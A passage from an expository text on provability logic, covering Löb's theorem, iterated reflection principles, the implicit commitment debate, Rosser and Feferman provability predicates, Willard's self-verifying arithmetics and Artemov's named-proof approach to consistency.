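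The two-case argument also gives a function that PA proves successful. Artemov calls such functions "gerrymandered", because if g did code a proof of a contradiction, the function would use that contradiction to prove that g does not code one. To exclude them, he also requires the function to come from an informal mathematical proof of consistency. Grobner similarly requires the function to identify the axioms a derivation uses and to rely on a proof that these finitely many axioms are consistent.

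This requirement is reasonable, but the informal proof is still what persuades us. The formal part establishes much less, as applying it to another system T shows. Suppose PA proves that for every g, PA proves "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If T were inconsistent, some g would code such a proof, and PA would prove by computation that it does. PA would then be inconsistent too. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, T is consistent", which is trivial when T is PA.

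The formal part is not trivial for every T. Let T be PA with the added axiom Con(PA), and suppose PA had a selector proof of T's consistency. PA would then prove "if PA is consistent, T is consistent". T has the premise as an axiom, so T would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. Artemov credits this limit to Kurahashi and Sinclaire. If T is consistent, PA still proves each instance of T's consistency, because it can check any given number by computation. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) describes other lists that have no selector proof even though PA proves every sentence on them.

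The following table compares what PA proves about three systems, assuming that PA is sound.

| System T | Does PA prove each instance "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T"? | Does PA prove that every such instance is provable in PA? | Does PA prove that T is consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a finite part of PA | yes | yes | yes |
| PA | yes | yes | no |
| PA with Con(PA) | yes | no | no |

One can accept all of Artemov's mathematics and still dispute whether the middle column deserves the name "proof of consistency". Such a proof does little for a reader who doubts PA, because PA would also prove that every such instance is provable in PA if it were inconsistent.

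### S cannot prove that the elimination rule is harmless

The earlier proof that the elimination rule is admissible assumed Σ1-soundness, which S cannot prove. Löb's theorem shows that S cannot prove the rule harmless in any other way either.

If the rule adds no theorems, then whenever S proves □A, S already proves A. For a given A, the sentence □□A → □A expresses this in S. This sentence has the form □B → B, with □A as B, so if S proves it, S also proves □A by Löb's theorem. If A is the sentence 0 = 1, written ⊥, S would then prove □⊥, which is a false Σ1 sentence if S is consistent. A Σ1-sound S therefore does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥, and so cannot prove that the rule is admissible.

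The contrapositive of the unprovable sentence states that if S is consistent, then S does not prove its own inconsistency. Some consistent systems do prove their own inconsistency, such as PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA). A Σ1-sound S cannot prove that it is not such a system, even on the assumption that it is consistent.

If S is Σ1-sound, it can prove that the rule is harmless for A, that is, □□A → □A, exactly when A is already one of its theorems. If S proves A, it proves □A by D1, and □□A → □A follows. Conversely, if S proves □□A → □A, it proves □A by Löb's theorem, and since S is Σ1-sound, it proves A.

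The assumption of Σ1-soundness matters because without it a system can prove that the elimination rule is safe when it is not, so a system's own proof of safety is no reason to trust the rule. PA with ¬Con(PA), for example, proves that it is inconsistent, so it proves □A for every A, and hence □□A → □A for every A. It therefore proves that the rule adds no new theorems, although a single use of the rule would let it derive 0 = 1.

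Logicians also call the elimination rule Parikh's rule, after Rohit Parikh, who introduced it in 1971. Visser and Zoethout call provability with this rule "fast provability" because the rule makes proofs shorter. They prove a version of the result that assumes only that S is consistent. Its proof takes place in a weak, sound fragment of arithmetic instead of S. If the fragment proved "if S with the rule proves 0 = 1, then S proves 0 = 1", it would also prove □□⊥ → □⊥. By the two-system version of Löb's theorem, it would then prove □⊥. Since the fragment is sound, S would be inconsistent.

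PA can justify a restricted form of the rule. For any named finite part F of PA, it proves "if F proves A, then A". So if PA proves "F proves A", then PA proves A, and by D1 and D2, PA also proves this implication. The unrestricted rule uses □A, which states only that A follows from some finite part of PA, without naming it, and no single proof in PA covers every finite part.

The last table takes PA as S and assumes that PA is Σ1-sound.

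| Claim | Does PA prove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If A → B and A are provable, B is provable. | yes | This is D2. |
| If the finite part F proves A, then A. | yes, for each F and each A | A partial truth predicate covers F and A. |
| Every finite part of PA is consistent. | no | In PA, this is equivalent to Con(PA). |
| For every g, PA proves "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1". | yes | Either a computation confirms it, or PA proves everything. |
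| No g codes a proof of 0 = 1. | no | This is Con(PA). |
| If PA proves □A, PA proves A. | only if PA proves A | Löb's theorem applies to □A. |
| If PA proves A, then A. | only if PA proves A | Löb's theorem applies to A. |

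## Trusting a system from a stronger one

S proves □A → A only when it proves A, but a stronger system can have the implication as an axiom. Let S₁ be S plus the axiom □A → A for every sentence A. The program from the opening example can then pass from □A to A in S₁ without searching for the proof in S.

The new axiom for A = ⊥ is Con(S), so S₁ proves that S is consistent. If S is sound, S₁ is sound too. If S is consistent but not sound, S₁ may be inconsistent. This happens, for example, when S is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA).

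S₁ also has a mechanically checkable list of axioms, so Löb's theorem applies to it. If □₁ stands for provability in S₁, then for any sentence A, S₁ proves □₁A → A only if it proves A. A program that reasons in S₁ and derives □₁A without finding the proof therefore still has no general way to infer A. It needs a system S₂ with the axioms □₁A → A, and the same problem in S₂ calls for an S₃. An agent that builds successors and insists on proving their reasoning sound would move down this sequence, because each successor would have to use a weaker system than its predecessor.

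### A system that asserts its own soundness

One could try to replace the sequence with a single scheme that also covers the new axioms. Let S* be S with the axiom □*A → A for every A, where □* means provability in S* itself. The diagonal lemma permits this self-reference, as it did for the single axiom of this kind in the puzzle about the deduction theorem. The axioms are still mechanically checkable, and S* satisfies D1 to D3.

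S* has the axiom □*A → A for every sentence A, so by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence and is inconsistent. The axiom for ⊥ alone would be enough. Halbach (2026) notes in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that Löb's theorem isn't needed when we have the whole scheme. The axiom for the Gödel sentence of S*, together with D1, already gives a contradiction.

If S is sound, the axioms of S₁ are safe because they concern only proofs in S, none of which use those axioms. The axioms of S*, by contrast, concern proofs that use the axioms of S* themselves.

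Combining all the finite stages does not produce a system that proves its own soundness either. Let Sω have the axioms of S, S₁, S₂ and so on. Any proof in Sω is a proof in some Sₙ, and for each n, Sω proves that if Sₙ proves A, then A. But as with the finite parts of PA, these separate results do not together prove the single statement that covers every n. By Löb's theorem, Sω proves that statement only if it proves A.

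### Consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

The soundness implications are one of three standard additions to S.

| Addition | New axioms |
|---|---|
| consistency | Con(S) |
| local reflection | □A → A, for each sentence A |
| uniform reflection | for every n, if A(n) is provable, then A(n); one axiom for each formula A(n) |

If S is sound, local reflection is strictly stronger than consistency, and uniform reflection is strictly stronger than local reflection.

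A universal sentence has the form "every n has property P", where a finite computation can check each case. The earlier argument about Goldbach's conjecture works for all such sentences, so the consistency statement Con(PA) is enough to give local reflection, □A → A, for every universal sentence A.

Local reflection also implies ¬□□⊥, which states that S does not prove its own inconsistency. This follows from two of its instances, □□⊥ → □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥, where □⊥ states that S is inconsistent. Kogure and Kurahashi (2023), in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, show that adding Con(S) to S is not enough to prove ¬□□⊥ if S is Σ1-sound. If it were enough, S would prove □□⊥ → □⊥, and so by Löb's theorem it would prove □⊥, which a Σ1-sound S cannot do.

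Kogure and Kurahashi also give a simple proof of a theorem by Lev Beklemishev about how much of local reflection a given conclusion needs. If a Σ₃ sentence follows from the soundness implications for all sentences, it follows from those for Σ₃ sentences alone. The same holds at every other level except that of universal sentences. The soundness implications for universal sentences amount to Con(S), which does not prove the universal sentence ¬□□⊥, although the full principle does.

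Uniform reflection supplies the general step that S lacked in the earlier example of N(g), "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Halbach notes that, over PA, uniform reflection is equivalent to the principle that if A(n) is provable for every n, then A(n) holds for every n. Local reflection gives A(n) only for each n separately.

### Sequences through the infinite ordinals

In 1939 Alan Turing proposed continuing the sequence beyond its finite stages. Ordinals number the positions: 0, 1, 2 and so on, then ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω + ω, and much later ω × ω, or ω². Any descent through the positions ends after finitely many steps. At a position such as ω + 1, we add to the previous system one of the three statements of its soundness. At a position such as ω, which has no immediate predecessor, we combine all the earlier systems.

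To go from Sω to the next system, we need an arithmetical formula for "provable in Sω", which requires a program that lists the earlier stages. Stephen Kleene's scheme encodes these programs as numbers called notations. The number 0 denotes the ordinal 0. If d denotes an ordinal, 2ᵈ denotes the next one. If program number e prints notations for ever larger ordinals, 3 × 5ᵉ denotes the first ordinal above them all. An ordinal from ω onwards has many notations, because different programs can list the stages below it. Systems built from different notations for the same ordinal can prove different theorems.

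Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, describe how much this choice matters. Turing showed that every true universal sentence has a notation for ω + 1 whose system proves it. He conjectured that local reflection would likewise be enough to prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture and proved that it becomes true if uniform reflection replaces local reflection.

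*Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2024) gives a short proof that shows why local reflection falls short. Let Q be PA with every true universal sentence as an axiom. No machine can list these axioms, but a formula of arithmetic can define them. Suppose Q proves every theorem of the system at some stage. The next stage adds, for each A, the implication "if the previous stage proves A, then A". There are two cases.

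- The previous stage proves A. Then Q proves A, and hence the implication.
- The previous stage does not prove A. Then "no number codes a proof of A at that stage" is a true universal sentence, so it is an axiom of Q, and the implication follows because its first half is false.

So local reflection never proves anything outside Q, and neither does consistency, which is weaker. Both also prove every true universal sentence, so they prove exactly the theorems of Q. The two cases also show that S₁ is consistent whenever S is Σ1-sound. All the theorems of S₁ follow from S and true universal sentences, which can contradict S only if S proves a false Σ1 sentence.

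The argument fails for uniform reflection. A(n) may be provable for some n and unprovable for others, and a single proof in Q can use only finitely many universal sentences to separate the two cases. PA with uniform reflection proves that Q is consistent. If Q were inconsistent, PA would refute some true universal sentence, since finitely many such sentences combine into one. Let A(n) be "n does not code a true universal sentence", which a partial truth predicate can express. For the code n of the refuted sentence, A(n) would be provable, so by uniform reflection n would not code a true universal sentence, which is a contradiction. Q cannot prove its own consistency, because Gödel's second theorem also holds for Q. Adding uniform reflection to PA once therefore proves something that no iteration of local reflection can.

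Feferman's proof that iterated uniform reflection yields every true sentence of arithmetic relies on the ω-rule, which infers "every n satisfies A(n)" from proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. In the recursive version, a program must print all of these proofs. Joseph Shoenfield had shown that PA with the recursive rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), Feferman simulated the rule by iterating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation.

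Pakhomov and colleagues give a simpler proof. For any arithmetical sentence B, they construct a computable ordering of numbers that has no infinite descent exactly when B is true. Iterating uniform reflection along this ordering, and then once more, proves induction along the ordering, which in turn proves B. PA cannot verify this by induction on the stages, because it does not always prove that the ordering has no infinite descent, so they use Löb's theorem instead. To prove a claim θ about all the stages, they show in PA that if θ is provable then θ holds, and Löb's theorem then gives θ.

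They also calculate how long the sequence must be. Feferman used ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)), but they show that ordinals below ω^ω are enough. For example, if there are infinitely many twin primes, a sequence of length ω + 1 proves it. Some true sentences of the same form, "for every x there is a y …", have no proof along any ordering of length ω or less.

### Why the sequences do not find truths

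Every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof somewhere in these sequences, but that gives us no way to discover which sentences are true. Turing's result for universal sentences shows why. In Frittaion's version of the construction, for the sentence "every n has P", each stage adds an axiom stating that the previous stage is consistent.

1. Write a program that, given n, tests whether 0, 1, …, n all have P. If they do, it prints the usual notation for n. If one of them fails, it prints 2ᵈ, where d is the notation 3 × 5ᵉ made from this program's own number e. A standard theorem about computation lets a program refer to its own number.
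2. If every number has P, the program prints the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so d denotes ω.
3. If some number lacks P, the program eventually prints 2ᵈ, so the system at d contains the system at 2ᵈ, which has the axiom "the system at d is consistent". The system at d then proves its own consistency and is inconsistent.
4. PA can carry out step 3, so it proves that if some number lacks P, the system at d is inconsistent.
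5. The system at 2ᵈ has the axiom that the system at d is consistent. It therefore proves that every number has P.

This argument works even if some number lacks P. For example, the sentence "every odd number above 1 is prime" is false. The program finds the exception 9 and prints 2ᵈ, and the system at 2ᵈ still proves the sentence because that system is inconsistent. Here d denotes no ordinal, since the descent from d through 2ᵈ leads back to d. For Goldbach's conjecture, we can write down d today, along with a proof of the conjecture from the system at 2ᵈ. But d denotes an ordinal only if the conjecture is true, so anyone who trusts the proof must already know that the conjecture is true.

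The same is true of the orderings for uniform reflection, since knowing that an ordering has no infinite descent amounts to knowing B. Choosing one path of notations in advance would not help either. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports a result of Feferman's that some paths reach every arithmetical truth, but no such path has even a Σ¹₁ definition, one that may begin with "there is a set of numbers such that", so a machine could not follow one. Feferman stressed that this limits what we can learn from the theorem about mathematical knowledge.

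Pakhomov and colleagues also conclude that the first ordinal at which a sentence becomes provable does not measure how much the sentence assumes, because every true sentence becomes provable before a fixed ordinal. That ordinal becomes a useful measure if we allow only natural notation systems, which logicians chose without any particular sentence in mind.

### The intuitionistic case

Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the axioms of PA but uses intuitionistic logic. Frittaion proves that the result for consistency and local reflection also holds over HA, where they reach exactly what follows from HA and the true universal sentences.

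Uniform reflection, by contrast, reaches exactly what HA proves with the recursive ω-rule. Albert Dragalin announced this result in 1969 but only sketched a proof, and Frittaion gives a new one. Over HA, the rule does not prove every truth, because everything it proves must have a computational interpretation. For example, "every program either halts or runs for ever" is true, but its interpretation would be a method for deciding which programs halt, and no such method exists. For each particular program, however, some stage proves that it halts or runs for ever.

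Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a translation that rewrites "or" and "there is" using "not", "and" and "every". For every true sentence, some iteration of uniform reflection over HA proves its translation, so the missing truths are provable in this weaker form. Intuitionistic logic therefore limits which formulations of a truth the sequences can prove, but the problem of choosing the notation remains.

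### Does accepting S commit us to its soundness?

Each step in these sequences requires someone who accepts S to accept more than S proves. Feferman thought the step needed no new evidence. In 1991 he wrote of larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". According to Colclough (2024), the philosopher Walter Dean introduced the name "implicit commitment thesis" in 2015. The thesis is that anyone who accepts the axioms of S is thereby committed to further statements, such as Con(S), that S does not prove.

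The thesis is attractive because accepting a system seems to mean being ready to assert whatever it proves. Someone who accepts PA but thinks it might prove 0 = 1 is then ready to assert what may, for all she knows, include a plain falsehood, so she seems both to trust PA and to doubt it.

Dean objected that a person's commitments depend on why she accepts the system. On William Tait's account of finitism, a finitist can accept every theorem of primitive recursive arithmetic, a system weaker than PA, but lacks the general concepts needed to judge the whole system sound. Daniel Isaacson holds that PA captures the truths we can see from our grasp of the numbers alone, while Con(PA) requires further ideas. Dean calls such systems epistemically stable, meaning that a person can have a coherent reason to accept them that doesn't extend to their reflection principles. If accepting PA automatically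 committed Isaacson to uniform reflection, his position would be incoherent, but it is coherent even if it is mistaken.

In *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (2019), Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza accept the examples and divide the commitment into two parts. Anyone who accepts S must accept a fixed "semantic core", which includes the claim that the axioms of S are true. Whether they must also accept reflection principles depends on their reasons for accepting S. The core can be weak. In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), Łełyk and Nicolai describe a theory that adds to PA a truth predicate and axioms under which each axiom of PA is true, yet proves no new arithmetic. This is because any one proof in the theory applies the predicate to only finitely many formulas, and PA can already define truth for those.

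This reply keeps the thesis in name but gives up its most interesting consequence, since a commitment that adds no arithmetic cannot take anyone from S to S₁. Other defenders try to keep the stronger conclusion. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* starts from mathematical certainty and argues that its version of the thesis escapes Dean's difficulties. Leon Horsten argued in 2021 that we can be entitled to believe that S is consistent without a proof, because the whole project of reasoning in S presupposes it. Halbach objects that people have made serious mistakes even in formulating rules of logic, so soundness proofs are worth having. He adds that he would not accept Horsten's argument in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam.

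Cezary Cieśliński's defence uses a new predicate, "believable". Under his axioms, every theorem of S is believable, and "every n satisfies A(n)" is believable if each A(n) is. For each number p, S proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A", and S also proves that all these sentences are provable. Each is therefore believable, and so is the general statement, which is the soundness implication □A → A. Cieśliński does not assume that whatever is believable is true, so the contradiction of S* does not arise. A person who finds the implication believable still has to decide to believe it, and she may do so if she knows of nothing against it. *Reflecting on believability* (2024) favours this account over its rivals, with some reservations.

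The argument depends mostly on the axiom about "every n". Under this axiom, a general statement is believable if all its instances are, but S cannot make the same step for provability. Someone with Isaacson's view of PA could accept each instance and reject that axiom.

Mateusz Łełyk and Nicolai derive uniform reflection from two assumptions that look weaker. The first, which they call invariance, is that if a simple procedure turns every proof in one system into a proof of the same sentence in another, and a weak system of arithmetic can verify this, then the second system carries all the commitments of the first. The second assumption is that if weak arithmetic proves that all of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are axioms of S, then accepting S commits us to "every n satisfies A(n)".

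The argument for uniform reflection for a formula A(n) uses the sentences "if p codes a proof of A(n) in S, then A(n)", one for each pair of numbers p and n. S proves every one of them, so adding them as axioms gives a system S′ with the same theorems as S. By the second assumption, accepting S′ commits us to the general statement about all p and n, which is uniform reflection for A(n). By invariance, accepting S commits us to it too.

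Łełyk and Nicolai show that neither assumption on its own has to take us beyond PA; the new strength comes from combining them. Invariance lets us adopt infinitely many theorems as axioms, and the second assumption then lets us treat them as if we had accepted them as a group from the start. But we accepted them only because S proves each one separately. A defender of a stable system can therefore say that S and S′ have the same theorems but that accepting S′ as a list of axioms requires a further reason. That seems a fair reply, so the derivation does more to identify what Dean's opponents need to assume than to refute him.

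Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, examines several arguments for the implicit commitment thesis and finds none convincing. Halbach goes further and suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". He suggests that we accept the soundness of PA because we quickly piece together an informal proof of it and then forget what the proof used. The proof requires a truth predicate for all sentences of arithmetic and induction for formulas containing that predicate, neither of which PA has. With these additions, we can prove that every axiom of PA is true and that the rules preserve truth.

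Halbach also gives an example in which repeated reflection leads to inconsistency. He starts with PA and a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain the predicate. The axioms for the predicate state only that truth behaves as it should with "not", "and" and "every". This system proves no arithmetical sentences that PA doesn't already prove. He then adds the axiom that every theorem of the system is true, then the axiom that every theorem of the enlarged system is true, and so on. The arithmetical theorems of every finite stage are true. But the system at stage ω proves, for some property, that each particular number has it and that some number lacks it, and the system at stage ω + 1 is inconsistent.

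If the thesis were correct, accepting the harmless starting system would commit us to a contradiction. A defender can answer that the starting system was unreasonable, as PA with ¬Con(PA) is, and that reflection only exposed the fault. Halbach grants that this answer is possible but asks what makes the system unreasonable, given that all its arithmetic is correct. Without an independent test of reasonableness, we could not safely accept the starting system until we had checked the whole sequence of reflections. For PA, however, the soundness proof with a truth predicate gives us a reason to accept S₁. Heck suggests reading such a proof as an explanation of why the reflection principles are true, even if it could not persuade someone who doubted them.

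## Systems that say more about their own soundness

A stronger system can prove S sound but cannot prove itself sound. Logicians have therefore tried changing S, or the formula that expresses provability in S, so that a system can prove more about itself.

The assertible liar argument limits all these attempts. Let P(A) mean that A is provable, assertible or acceptable in some other sense, and suppose that the system proves P(A) whenever it proves A, as D1 requires. Let G be a sentence that the system proves equivalent to ¬P(G). If the system also proved P(G) → G, it would prove both ¬P(G) and P(G), as before.

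If D1 and the diagonal lemma hold, no consistent system proves P(A) → A for every A. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, gives the argument for a predicate that means "provable in this very system". The argument uses neither D2 nor D3, so it still applies to a system that gives up either one, even though such a system may be able to prove a sentence that looks like its own consistency.

### Rosser's and Feferman's predicates

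Rosser introduced his predicate in 1936 to improve Gödel's first theorem. In one version, □ᴿA means that some number codes a proof of A in S and no smaller number codes a proof of an opposite of A. The opposites of A are ¬A and, if A has the form ¬B, also B. If S is consistent, it never proves an opposite of a theorem, so □ᴿ applies to exactly the theorems of S.

S nevertheless proves ¬□ᴿ⊥. It has a proof of ¬⊥, with some code k. No number above k can make □ᴿ⊥ true, because the smaller number k codes a proof of ¬⊥. S can also check each number up to k and verify that none codes a proof of ⊥.

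A similar finite check shows that □ᴿ satisfies D1. D2 or D3 must therefore fail, since the three together would make ¬□ᴿ⊥ unprovable. To see how D2 can fail, suppose that A → B and A both pass Rosser's test. Joining their proofs gives a proof of B, but a proof of ¬B might have a smaller code. This never happens if S is consistent, but S cannot prove that it never happens.

Which condition fails depends on the construction. According to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and also Toshiyasu Arai, found Rosser predicates that satisfy D2, and Arai found others that satisfy D3. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs three more Rosser predicates to show that certain other sets of conditions are too weak to imply versions of Gödel's second theorem.

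Feferman's 1960 approach restricts the axioms instead. With the axioms of PA arranged in a list, □ᶠA means that A is provable from the axioms up to some point in the list and that those axioms are consistent. Then □ᶠ⊥ would mean that a consistent set of axioms proves ⊥, so PA refutes it at once.

D1 holds for □ᶠ because PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. D2 holds too, because if two proofs use different stretches of the list, the longer one contains the shorter. So D3 fails. The usual proof of D3 relies on □A being a Σ1 sentence, and □ᶠA is not one, because no finite search can confirm that a set of axioms is consistent.

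An argument in Whittle, adapted to PA, shows how much □ᶠ differs from ordinary provability. PA proves ¬□ᶠCon(PA), the statement that Con(PA) is not provable in Feferman's sense.

1. Reason in PA and suppose □ᶠCon(PA). Then PA proves Con(PA) in the ordinary sense too.
2. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove about itself, PA is inconsistent. So □⊥ holds.
3. □⊥ is a Σ1 sentence. A few axioms, which PA proves consistent, are enough to prove any true Σ1 sentence, so □ᶠ□⊥ holds.
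4. □ᶠCon(PA) and □ᶠ□⊥ give □ᶠ⊥ by D2, and PA refutes □ᶠ⊥.

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the corresponding sentence with □. An inconsistent system proves everything, so ¬□Con(PA) implies Con(PA).

### Whether the provable sentence expresses consistency

*What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) points out that every theory counts as consistent under Rosser's definition, even an inconsistent one. If a theory proves both A and ¬A, only the proof with the smaller code counts. A sentence and its negation therefore never both count as provable. S can prove this, but the proof gives no information about S's axioms.

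Whittle makes the point with the system of Gottlob Frege's *Grundgesetze*, in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. If we build Rosser's test into the definition of a proof in that system, it becomes "consistent" too. The interesting question is whether the system would still be consistent without the test, and for PA that is the question we started with. If we leave the system alone and change only the predicate, Whittle objects that we are no longer talking about provability, since we have shown that 0 = 1 lacks some other property that happens to coincide with it.

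A defender of Rosser's predicate can reply that a provability predicate only has to apply to the right sentences. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) calls a predicate "standard" only if it satisfies D1 to D3. Grobner describes a long debate, with Michael Detlefsen as a leading participant, over whether these conditions are part of the notion of provability or merely convenient. But the reply doesn't help with consistency, because Rosser's predicate applies to the right sentences only if S is consistent. Anyone who reads ¬□ᴿ⊥ as "S is consistent" has already assumed that S is consistent.

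The altered predicates make little difference to the program that has proved that A is provable and needs to derive A. Both □ᴿA and □ᶠA imply □A, so if S is Σ1-sound, inferring A from a proof of either adds no theorems. S also proves □ᴿA → A for every sentence A that it refutes, which Löb's theorem rules out for □. S still does not prove this implication when A is the Gödel sentence built from □ᴿ.

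Whittle prefers to add a new symbol Pr to the language, intended to mean "provable in the enlarged system". Two rules let us infer Pr(A) from A and ¬Pr(A) from ¬A. If the original system is sound, so is the enlarged one. The enlarged system proves ¬Pr(⊥) because it proves ¬⊥. It also proves Pr(A) exactly when it proves A, so adding a rule that infers A from Pr(A) would produce no new theorems.

This simple version cannot prove the general statement that no sentence is provable together with its negation. Whittle uses a more elaborate version for that. Also, the rule from ¬A to ¬Pr(A) is correct only because the system is consistent. The system therefore relies on its consistency whenever it uses the rule, so deriving ¬Pr(⊥) gives no independent evidence that the system is consistent.

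### Arithmetics that assert their own consistency

We can also keep the ordinary meaning of "consistent" and add the claim as an axiom. Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, studied the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms, including this one". Adding it to PA produces an inconsistent system, as we saw with S*. Willard (2011) notes in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* that Stephen Kleene and others had already warned of this. Willard looked for systems weak enough to contain the axiom and remain consistent.

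These systems treat addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers, so they can express "x times y is z" without needing an axiom that every x and y have a product. They can still name each particular number. The strongest consistency claim they can make depends on which operations they assume always have a result and on which kind of proof the claim covers.

- Some systems assume that every number has a successor and that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product. They can assert their own consistency for a restricted kind of proof called a semantic tableau.
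- Some systems do not even assume that every number has a successor. They can assert their own consistency for ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens.

Willard describes limits close to these examples. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák and others, showed that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it assumes that every number has a successor and that the addition and multiplication relations obey the usual algebraic laws. Willard showed that natural systems that also assume that sums and products always exist cannot prove their own consistency even for tableau proofs.

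A tableau proof of A starts from the axioms and ¬A, breaks these formulas into their parts, and shows that every way of making them all true leads to a contradiction. It has no step like modus ponens, so it cannot prove a lemma and then use it. Every ordinary proof has a tableau counterpart, but it can be enormously longer. A system that cannot prove that there are numbers large enough to code such a tableau cannot prove that the tableau exists, so it cannot establish D2 for tableau proofs.

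Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2, squaring n times gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has more than 2ⁿ binary digits, while doubling n times gives a number with only n + 2. Gödel's argument needs codes for proofs about other proofs, and a system with multiplication can prove that much larger codes exist.

Many of these systems still prove every universal sentence that PA proves, once we rewrite it in terms of the relations. For example, they can prove that whenever x times y is z, y times x is also z. But they cannot prove that such a z exists for every x and y.

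Consistency has to be an axiom here because, without modus ponens, a tableau proof cannot use a theorem. Willard describes the axiom as a kind of instinctive faith and concedes that this is less than a full proof. Our reason to believe that such a system is consistent comes from his proofs about it, made outside the system.

Pudlák found a different way for a weak system to prove part of its own consistency, using a cut. A cut is a property that the system proves is true of 0, of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, and of every number below one that has it. The system can then prove that any particular number has the property, but without the right induction axiom it may be unable to prove that all numbers do. According to Willard, essentially every system with finitely many axioms has a cut for which it proves that no number in the cut codes a tableau proof of 0 = 1. No cut works for ordinary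 proofs, even in very weak arithmetic.

Willard's axiom rules out only a proof of 0 = 1. In PA, assuming Con(PA) also lets us derive A from □A when A is a universal sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture. But that argument combines a proof of A with a refutation of A, so it does not carry over directly to tableaux. Willard's systems prove every true Σ1 sentence, so D1 holds for them. By the argument about G, they cannot prove "if A has a proof, then A" for every A.

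### Proofs that the system can name

S can prove the soundness implication t:A → A for a particular number t, where t:A means that t codes a proof of A in S. Artemov (1999) derives this implication in *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* by checking whether t codes a proof of A.

- If it does, S proves A, and therefore t:A → A.
- If it does not, S can verify this by computation. So S proves ¬(t:A), and therefore t:A → A.

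This method gives a proof of the implication for each t and A, whether or not S is consistent. But the derivation differs for each t, and □A → A would need a single proof that covers every t. By Löb's theorem, S has such a proof only if it proves A.

D1 fails for t:A because no single t is a proof of every theorem, so the argument about G does not apply. Let L be a sentence that S proves equivalent to "t does not code a proof of L". Since S proves t:L → L, it proves ¬(t:L), and therefore L. This only means that the proof of L we have just found has a code other than t, which is not a contradiction.

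In a 1938 lecture, Gödel suggested reasoning about named proofs, and Artemov developed the idea into the logic of proofs in the 1990s. Besides t:A → A, this logic has three main principles about operations on proofs.

- s:(A → B) → (t:A → (s·t):B). The proof s·t applies modus ponens to the conclusions of s and t.
- t:A → !t:(t:A). The proof !t records the check that t proves A.
- t:A → (s+t):A, and likewise for s. The proof s+t proves whatever either of the two proves, since a proof here may have several conclusions.

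The principles for s·t and !t are D2 and D3 with the proofs written out.

Artemov's derivation of t:A → A does not help a program that has only □A, because the program has no specific proof t to put into the implication. A program that has t can check it directly, and the derivation begins with that same check, so it saves no work.

The program from the opening example can name its proof n of □A. *Properties of Selector Proofs* cites a result of Elena Nogina that a Σ1-sound S proves n:□A → A for every n and A. The program can also verify n:□A, so S proves A. But if n is a proof of □A, the obvious way to derive the implication is to find a proof of A first, which is the search the program was meant to avoid.

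### Verifiers that extend themselves

Artemov applied named proofs to proof checkers that accept new rules. He calls a rule "from C infer B" implicitly verified if S proves that B is provable whenever C is. Davis and Schwartz's checker requires this of new rules. He calls a checker stable if adding such rules never lets it prove new theorems.

He shows that a checker is stable exactly when the elimination rule is admissible. For one direction, suppose S proves □B. Then S also proves □(0 = 0) → □B, so the rule "from 0 = 0 infer B" is implicitly verified. With this rule, the checker accepts B. If the checker is stable, S already proves B.

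A Σ1-sound S therefore cannot prove its own stability, just as it cannot prove that the elimination rule is admissible. Artemov argues that proving stability in successively stronger systems would mean going through every iteration of local reflection, and no theory with a mechanically checkable list of axioms can cover them all.

His alternative requires more from the user. To add the rule "from C infer B", the user must supply a computable function f and a proof in S that if y codes a proof of C, then f(y) codes a proof of B. We can then turn any proof that uses the new rule into an ordinary one by working through it from the axioms onwards and applying f wherever the new rule appears. S can prove that this conversion always works, so the guarantee does not depend on S being Σ1-sound.

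The system T, formed by adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA, shows the difference. Since T proves □⊥, the rule "from 0 = 0 infer 0 = 1" is implicitly verified in T, and using it once gives a contradiction. But nobody can supply the function f, because it would have to return a particular number when applied to a proof of 0 = 0, and T can prove that this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

Artemov argues that users usually have the extra information anyway, because a person who shows that a proof exists normally knows how to build it. This seems right for algebraic simplification, where the procedure follows the steps of an ordinary proof. His requirement makes it safe to add rules, but it does not let users accept A when they know only that some proof of A exists.

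### Consistency as a list of statements

Artemov later used named proofs to argue that PA can prove its own consistency. He replaces Con(PA) with the list N(0), N(1), N(2), ..., where N(x) means that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. He then gives a function s, called a selector, for which PA proves that for every x, s(x) codes a proof of N(x).

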